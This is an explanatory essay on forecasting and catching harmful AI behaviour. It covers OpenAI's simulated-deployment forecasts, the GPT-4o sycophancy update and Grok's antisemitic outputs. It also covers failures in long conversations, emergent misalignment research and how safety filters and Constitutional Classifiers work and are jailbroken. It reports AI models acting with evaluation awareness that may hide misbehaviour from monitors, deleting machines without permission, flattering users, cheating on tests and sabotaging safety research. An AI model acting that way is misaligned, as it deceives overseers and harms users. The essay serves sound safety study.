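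In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't fairly check how the GPT-5.5 forecasts had turned out, because it had changed its simulation and measurement too much since making them. It said it would prioritize such checks in future cards. For harassment, the forecast was 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, yet OpenAI found no significant difference between the two models in this category. Most of that sixfold drop therefore probably comes from the new way of measuring.

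This is a serious weakness in practice, because the fifth step only works if the developer keeps the graders fixed between the forecast and the check, and a company that is still improving its tools has good reasons to change them. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping the old graders and running them once more after the release. So far, the evidence for the method's accuracy comes mainly from the GPT-5.4 study and the retrospective forecasts in the same paper.

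OpenAI made a rough check of one later forecast against real use. It had simulated its own programmers using GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5. When the company monitored real use by its staff, it saw an increase similar in size to the one it had predicted. In one incident, the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it picked three others and began a destructive clean-up without asking.

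For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks. Its monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a fall of 53%. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. On a slightly smaller set of tasks, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, had 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol and showed evaluation awareness in 4.8% of runs.

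If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, the forecast is too optimistic. To check this, OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks on which neither model had expressed suspicion, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. The company also argues that the original traffic is a poor basis for comparison because it came from several models. It notes that a judge mistook simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time.

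These points are reasonable but not conclusive. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, so its verdicts can't show what Astra noticed. Leaving out the tasks with voiced suspicion helps only if the model writes its suspicions down, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra controls its reasoning better than earlier models and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The monitor that counts unwanted actions also relies on that reasoning, so some of the 53% fall could come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. The close match between real and replayed chats for GPT-5.2 may not hold for newer models and more complex tasks.

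### A public version with WildChat

Only the company that runs a chatbot has its users' private conversations. To test whether outsiders could also forecast a model's failures this way, OpenAI's researchers repeated the experiment with WildChat, the public collection from which Schwarzer and Niekum took their toxic messages. WildChat's creators gathered about a million conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published.

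In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts from these answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Besides lacking private data, outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and other misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

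These results are surprisingly good for conversations that are two to three years old, but they are less useful than they sound, because a factor of 2.44 is larger than most of the changes between successive models that a forecast is supposed to detect.

A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), tested five OpenAI models in 19 categories. It covers more models than the paper and uses a slightly different list of categories, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. In the companion study, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six categories most closely connected to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, the errors were on average about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few very large misses probably account for much of that average,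 but the shortness of the sampled conversations also explains the weakness. About two thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Their ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that uses invented scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both. They aren't sure why, but both methods may be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, instead of the dangerous behaviour that Petri is meant to provoke. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Without private data from the other companies, nobody can check whether the ranking matches how those companies' models behave with their own users.

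### Failures too rare to replay

Finding failures that are ten times rarer requires replaying about ten times as many conversations. In its experiments, OpenAI couldn't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's scale, a failure at that rate would still happen thousands of times a week.

The researchers suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, much as importance sampling does for a single request. This could make some rare failures measurable. It wouldn't reveal failures that depend on a new feature, such as a tool the old model lacked, if nothing in the old conversations would lead the new model to use it. The researchers therefore still consider red-teaming and other targeted tests necessary. They give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations,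 which will probably not show up in a simulation of one million.

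## Harmful behaviour first discovered after release

Testing missed the best-known failures of released chatbots even though they were not rare, and people noticed some of them within hours. Some failures came from a change to a model or its instructions, and others appeared only in conversations longer than the ones developers usually test. Laboratory experiments have also shown that training can change a model's behaviour far more broadly than its developer intended.

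### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

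OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update. Automated tests covered personality as well as skills such as maths and coding. Safety tests checked mainly for direct harm by malicious users and for bad answers on subjects like suicide and health. Experienced staff also chatted with the model to see how it felt to use. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

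None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the automated results were good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it.

The A/B test was the closest of these to real use, but it was badly suited to catching this fault. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the test.

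OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, since a user can give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and later regret following its advice.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched users' reactions over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people were using the product each week. OpenAI could correct the problem quickly because it still had an earlier version. The company promised to test for sycophancy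 before future releases and to treat problems of personality or honesty as reasons to block one.

### Old instructions in Grok

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025), which 16 members of the US Congress signed. Grok also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's home and assaulting them.

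Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the software around the model accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI blamed three lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. With these instructions, Grok echoed the extremist posts it was replying to. xAI noticed the problem the next morning and disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update.

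In a letter obtained by Jewish Insider, the company's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, later told lawmakers that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update and that the underlying model had not changed. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". If this account is right, xAI tested a different system from the one it later ran, because a few extra lines of text were enough to change the model's behaviour completely. A safety test therefore applies only to the combination of model and instructions tested, and a developer needs to repeat it whenever either changes.

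xAI also had reason to know that Grok's instructions were a weak point. In May 2025 the chatbot had said it was sceptical that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised new checks to stop anyone from changing the prompt without review. PolitiFact lists two other incidents from that year. In February, users found that someone had manipulated Grok's answers so that it would not name Musk as a source of misinformation, and in May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked.

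Rosen and colleagues asked xAI which of the promised checks it had introduced and whether there had been any warning signs before the July update. A review of deliberate edits to the prompt might not have caught the July fault, because a change to other code introduced the old instructions. A short test after every change, in which the finished chatbot answered a few extremist posts, would have had a good chance of catching it. xAI said afterwards that it had added more testing before release.

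### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI published this after several people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. The same month, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued the company for wrongful death.

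In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a reporter during a long conversation. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of chats.

Most tests are too short to find failures that emerge only in long conversations. According to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), multi-turn tests commonly last three to ten turns, while one Belgian case of harm involved six weeks of conversation with a chatbot. In the paper's experiments, a model's safety on the first turn did not reliably predict its behaviour in later turns.

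It is harder to show why longer conversations go wrong. One reason is that the model has more chances to fail. If every reply had the same 5% chance of breaking a rule, 20 replies would include at least one violation 64% of the time, even though the model was as safe at the end as at the start. People may also put more pressure on the model as the conversation continues, or reveal a danger so gradually that no single message looks alarming.

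Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, measured how far into a conversation a model first crosses a boundary. They had GPT-5.2 play 50 invented patients, each of whom talked to DeepSeek-chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 also judged the replies and ended the conversation at the first breach, which was usually a guarantee, such as telling a patient that they would definitely be fine. When the patients followed a fixed path of rising pressure, the first breach came at turn 9.21 on average. When the patients adapted to the model's replies and exploited any weakness, it came at turn 4.64, though the share of conversations with a breach was similar.

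A single-message test would miss most failures that come this late. But later turns brought both more pressure and more chances to fail, so the experiment doesn't show that the models' safeguards weakened as the conversation went on. The results with adaptive patients also show that the timing of failures depends heavily on the user.

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it matters how a user reveals distress, keeping conversation length constant. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. All used the same 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend. Each scenario included five signs of distress that were worrying together, though none amounted to a crisis alone. The user either mentioned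 all five in the 21st message or spread them through the conversation.

The support workers decided what counted as an adequate reply to each scenario, from suggesting help while finishing the task to putting the task aside and addressing the person's safety. The table shows how often the models met this standard across more than 7,400 conversations.

| Models | Signs in one message | Signs scattered |
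|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

Length alone can't explain these differences, because every conversation had the same number of turns before the evaluated reply. The models might have failed to connect the scattered signs or given less weight to earlier ones. Either way, a developer who tests a model only on clear, concentrated signs of distress will overestimate how well it protects people who mention their troubles in passing. The much smaller drop for the two Claude models suggests that this weakness is avoidable.

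A reply can fall short of the support workers' standard without being harmful. A model that helps with dinner and overlooks the user's distress, for example, may not have broken any policy. Experts also disagree about what makes a good reply. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies and agreed poorly, because some prioritised safety while others prioritised cultural context or keeping the person engaged. But a drop from at least 26% to at most 6% is too large to attribute to disagreement over standards, especially since the same standard applied to both versions of each scenario.

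Correcting this weakness has taken much longer than withdrawing the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had no earlier version to restore, because older models had the same problem. After a later update to GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that answers in several areas of mental health failed to comply fully with its guidelines 65 to 80% less often. The Decoder reports that the company put the model's reliability above 95% even in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* still announced further changes in May 2026 for cases where risk emerges over time. The company has also introduced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

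Peart and colleagues published their results in November 2026, 15 months after OpenAI's August statement. GPT-5.5 was one of the four models that rarely met the standard when the signs of distress were scattered. OpenAI's figure of 95% measures compliance with the company's own guidelines on its own test conversations, so both results can be true, but the gap suggests that those conversations made distress easier to recognise.

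### Unexpected effects of training

A fault can also arise when training teaches a model more than its developer intended. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI, discovered it by accident and reported it in February 2025.

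Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for computer code with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. But when the researchers asked it to rate its alignment, or how well its behaviour matched human values, it gave itself only 40 out of 100.

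The model refused when asked for a napalm recipe. But in response to harmless questions, it said that AI should enslave humans and advised someone who was tired of their husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. A safety test made up entirely of dangerous requests might therefore have missed the change.

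The researchers then varied the training examples. Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, described the results in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The misalignment disappeared when the code was secure, and mostly disappeared when the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore apparently came from the assistant giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user, not from the flawed code itself. Evans also described a small survey of people who had not heard the result. They did not expect it, and he knew of no theory that had predicted it. Though informal, the survey is better evidence of surprise than anyone's later memory of what they had believed.

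This was a laboratory finding, and the model never went on sale. The same thing could happen by accident if ordinary training contains similar lessons. Evans points to a more realistic experiment at Anthropic, in which a model could earn a high score on some coding tasks by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, and when Anthropic used it for real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. OpenAI's researchers got a milder result when they trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Calculator hacking, which reached ChatGPT's users, also came from a flaw in the training reward, though it was a single bad habit rather than a general change in behaviour.

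### What later research has explained

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

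On this account, the model learned in its original training to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Fine-tuning on harmful answers makes it more likely to talk like a villain. Evans suggests that the model learns this more easily than it learns to be malicious about code and kind about everything else, because its training data contain few people like that.

Wang and colleagues found that the toxic feature sometimes became more active before their ordinary tests showed any misbehaviour, so developers could use it as an early warning. They also removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code by training it on about 200 harmless examples. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick fixes. A few good examples also seemed to fix its models almost at once, but largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. When the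 lengths were matched, the models could again switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that the effect is a predictable result of the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test prompts, then measured how far each prompt was from the average training example. After fine-tuning, the prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

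Li and colleagues also rewrote some of the training data, turning advice into code or code into advice while keeping the content the same. The rate of misalignment fell by about half on average. If the model had simply taken on an evil character, the format should have mattered less, and prompting a model to play such a character did not produce the same link with distance.

Newer evidence also supports the persona account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that exist before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Amplifying them in a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The two accounts could both be partly right, with a persona causing the bad answers and the distance from the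 training data affecting how strongly each prompt brings it out. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

Both accounts imply that the model contains some information about the outcome before anyone fine-tunes it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the model's activity on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. But these predictions only cover which prompts will draw the worst answers once a developer has chosen harmful training data. Li and colleagues also averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the pattern look neater than it would for single prompts. A developer could use the distances to decide what to test first, but not to identify which innocent-looking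 dataset will make a model misaligned.

### Harm that was foreseen but not prevented

Some harms occur after release because users ask for something plainly forbidden and the system provides it. From late 2025, Grok generated sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Common Sense Media's (2026) risk assessment of Grok cites a Bloomberg report that the chatbot was producing thousands of images of undressed people an hour. Because Grok has its own account on X, people could see and share the results in public, which spread the harm and made it hard to overlook.

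X already prohibited illegal content and punished users who posted it. After nearly a week of criticism, its safety team responded that anyone who prompted Grok to make such material would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* reports that the statement offered no apology for what Grok could do. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

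Users are responsible for requesting such images, but the operator may still have foreseen the requests. OpenAI also classed a thief who poses as a shopkeeper as human misuse, but the thief has to hide the purpose of a question that honest people also ask. Someone who asks for a sexual image of a real child doesn't need to disguise the request, and nobody has an honest reason to make it. A developer can also test for this directly, as OpenAI did with its image model.

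Unforeseen harm and harm that was foreseen but not prevented need different remedies. If nobody had thought of a failure, the developer needs a broader search before release and better monitoring afterwards. If the developer knew about the danger and released the product anyway, more research into prediction would not have helped. How quickly a harm is corrected also depends on the operator's choices. xAI switched Grok off within 16 hours when it praised Hitler, but after nearly a week of complaints about the images, the company had only warned users.

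### Were these failures unpredictable?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that large models have too many uses for anyone to anticipate every way they could go wrong. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the GPT-4o update, writing "We can't predict every issue." Both statements are true, for much the same reasons that Ganguli and colleagues gave in 2022, but they don't show that these particular failures were unpredictable.

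The GPT-4o update is a weak example of an unpredictable failure. Researchers had been studying sycophancy in language models since at least 2023, and OpenAI's Model Spec had an entire section against it, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). OpenAI could have measured sycophancy before release but had not set up a test for it. The company might not have predicted that this mixture of rewards would cause the problem, but a test of the finished model detects sycophancy whatever the cause. Similarly, testers could have noticed Grok's antisemitic replies without knowing about the old instructions.

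It is less clear that OpenAI ignored a usable warning when some testers felt that the model was slightly off. Experienced testers may have vague doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI hasn't published how often this happens. If they object to nine good updates for every bad one, always following their advice would delay many improvements. Their doubts did justify a closer look, though. Spending a few days comparing the old and new models' answers to people who were angry or wanted praise would have been much less disruptive than withdrawing the update.

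By 2025, developers could foresee the general problem with long conversations because they knew that models could behave differently after many turns. They had less reason to expect that scattering the same five signs of distress across a conversation would make such a difference, and measuring the effect took a controlled experiment.

Emergent misalignment is the strongest evidence that harmful behaviour can be truly unpredictable, because people who didn't know the result failed to guess it. Before Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident, a developer who had trained a model on flawed code would have had no obvious reason to test it by asking for marriage advice. It became easier to predict once researchers knew what to look for, and developers can now ask a fine-tuned model innocent questions or check its internal features for a toxic persona.

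## How filters decide and how often they are wrong

Testing before release misses some failures, so operators also run filters while people use the model. Adjusting a filter to catch more of the harmful text usually makes it block more of the harmless text too.

### From text to decision

A filter can examine the request, the answer or both together. Blocking a bad request saves the computation needed to answer it, but the model might have refused anyway. Checking the answer targets the harm more directly, but the answer alone may not be enough to judge by, as with the list of shoplifting methods.

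Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter on answers has to score them before they are complete. It computes a new score every few tokens and stops the answer if the score gets too high, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Anthropic in which a software error gave attackers up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

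Most filters are language models, usually small ones, that their makers have trained further on examples labelled harmful or harmless. From each new text the filter calculates a number z, which is higher the more the text resembles the harmful examples, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 3 gives 0.95. A score of 0.95 tends to mean less than a 95% chance that the text is harmful, because harmful examples are usually far more common in the training data than in real use.

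A filter blocks a message when its score is above a set threshold. Suppose a filter gives 0.97 to a request for a nerve agent recipe, 0.8 to a disguised version of the same request, 0.7 to a medical student's question about how nerve agents affect the body, and 0.02 to a question about cakes. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the student's question along with both dangerous requests. A threshold of 0.9 allows the student's question but also the disguised request. A threshold of 0.75 would block only the two dangerous requests, but across millions of messages the scores of harmful and harmless text overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Each threshold has its own detection rate (the share of harmful items the filter catches) and false positive rate (the share of harmless items it wrongly flags), and raising the threshold lowers both.

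Sharma and colleagues used one filter for requests and another for answers, and tried many pairs of thresholds. They kept the pair that caught the most attacks while staying within limits on false positives. For example, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. The right limits depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

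A filter can send a flagged request to a less powerful model instead of refusing it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does this with restricted requests about biology and cybersecurity, and tells the user so. This makes a false positive less disruptive.

### Three designs

The traditional filter is a small classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers label thousands of examples according to their policy, but the classifier never receives the policy and has to infer the rules from the labels. It is fast and costs little to run, but when the policy changes, the developers need new labels and have to train it again.

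A newer design uses a reasoning model that takes a written policy and a piece of text as input, then writes out its reasoning and a decision. OpenAI released two open models of this type, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. Because the operator supplies the policy each time the model runs, changing the rules only requires editing the policy. A gaming forum, for example, could use the same model to find posts about cheating.

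This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and in some recent launches such checks used up to 16% of total computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, a small classifier therefore picks out relevant content first, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of items right in the main internal test, and Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. These figures understate how often the models were right on a single policy, because the test applied several policies to each item and counted the item as wrong if the model made a mistake on any of them. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get about 47% of items entirely right, if its mistakes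 were independent. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

The third design, a linear probe, uses the main model's internal activity. As the main model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get z. Since the main model has already produced these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

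A single odd token can make a probe's score jump. Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, therefore averaged z over 16 tokens during training. They also gave more weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful, so that it wouldn't learn to flag the harmless opening of a harmful answer. About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attacks got past the probe. This was almost as good as a separate filter built from a small Claude model, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than either alone. But a probe needs access to the main model's internal activity, which companies that build on a closed model don't have.

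### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful. It depends on prevalence as well as on the filter. Let π be the prevalence of harmful messages, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Out of N messages, πN are harmful, and the filter flags dπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and the filter flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

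precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose 100 of a million messages are harmful, and a filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It catches 95 harmful messages and misses 5. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Only 95 of its roughly 5,095 flags, or about 1.9%, are correct.

The table shows how this changes with the false positive rate and the prevalence, for a million messages and a detection rate of 95%.

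| Harmful messages | False positive rate | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 9,500 | 495 | 95% |

When harmful messages are rare, lowering the false positive rate improves precision far more than raising the detection rate. In the first row, catching all 100 harmful messages would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting false positives tenfold would raise it to 16%. For half the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless messages.

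A filter with 1.9% precision is still informative, since a flagged message is about 186 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. A flag is therefore a good reason to check the message again, but a poor reason to ban its sender. Overall accuracy is misleading here because this filter is right on 99.5% of messages, while a program that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99%.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

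Anthropic has published more about its filters than most companies, including their drawbacks for users. Sharma and colleagues started with a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers of each kind. The researchers then had these examples translated, paraphrased and reworked in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the filters on the results. When the rules change, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

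Anthropic tested two versions of its filter. The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people tried, spending a total of more than 3,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a real product.

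The second version was practical, but covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that was not statistically significant. They also needed 23.7% more computing power. The 0.38-point figure is often quoted, but it applies only to the chemical weapons filters. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improvements to the full range of weapons, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

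The 86% also depends on which attacks are used. On a sample of requests from the human attackers, Claude gave harmful answers only about 14% of the time without filters, 2% with the filter on requests and 0.5% with both filters. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers only 16% of the time, probably because many attackers had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer dangerous.

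In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its filters that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for the first five days of the week-long contest. In the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't change the filters during the contest, though a real attacker could spend longer than a week.

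Later tests showed that separate filters for requests and answers can miss exchanges that look harmful only when both sides are examined together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the request filter with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the request. This took more computation, so they added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a probe. The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

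| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious failures found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received. Two stages help because a filter's precision rises with the prevalence of harmful messages among those it checks. If 100 messages in a million are harmful and the probe passes on 55,000 messages, including all 100 harmful ones, the prevalence rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 550 before the second stage begins. But a harmful exchange that the probe misses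 never gets a second check.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the earlier one, a large and convincing reduction. The fall in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes it as 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those figures come from different tests. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall was about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any harmful messages that were correctly flagged. If 100 messages in a million were harmful and the system caught 95 of them, 19% of its 500 flags would be correct.

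The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the final system is harder to break. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation assumes the attempts were independent, but they weren't, because each attacker made many. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,700 hours, but experts outside the reward programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

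### Open filters on unfamiliar data

Anyone can download an open filter and test it on new data. Most recent comparisons come from teams introducing their own filter, so their rankings deserve some suspicion, but the weaknesses they report in other filters are still useful to know.

These comparisons usually report F1, which combines precision P with the detection rate d:

F1 = 2Pd / (P + d)

F1 depends on how common harmful messages are in the data. On a test where half the messages are harmful, the filter from the worked example, which catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, has an F1 of 97%. On real traffic with 100 harmful messages per million, the same filter has an F1 of 3.7%. A high F1 on a public test therefore doesn't mean that most flags in deployment will be right.

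*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an F1 of 92.1% for the best open request filter in its comparison, which the paper's own team built. The paper also notes a gap in the coverage of its answer filter. The team trained that filter on finished answers, which differ from the long discussion of a harmful request that a reasoning model may write before declining it.

False positive rates vary far more between filters than F1 does. In *Exstill* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard, an open filter from Alibaba, flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless items. One of the paper's own new filters flagged 9.8% and recognised harm about as well as the larger Qwen3Guard. On the thousand hardest OR-Bench requests, the Qwen3Guard models flagged 72.7% to 82.2% and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%, while the paper's two filters flagged 7.2% and 14.9%. People rarely send requests like these,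 so the figures don't predict false positives in ordinary use. gpt-oss-safeguard might also have performed differently with a different written policy.

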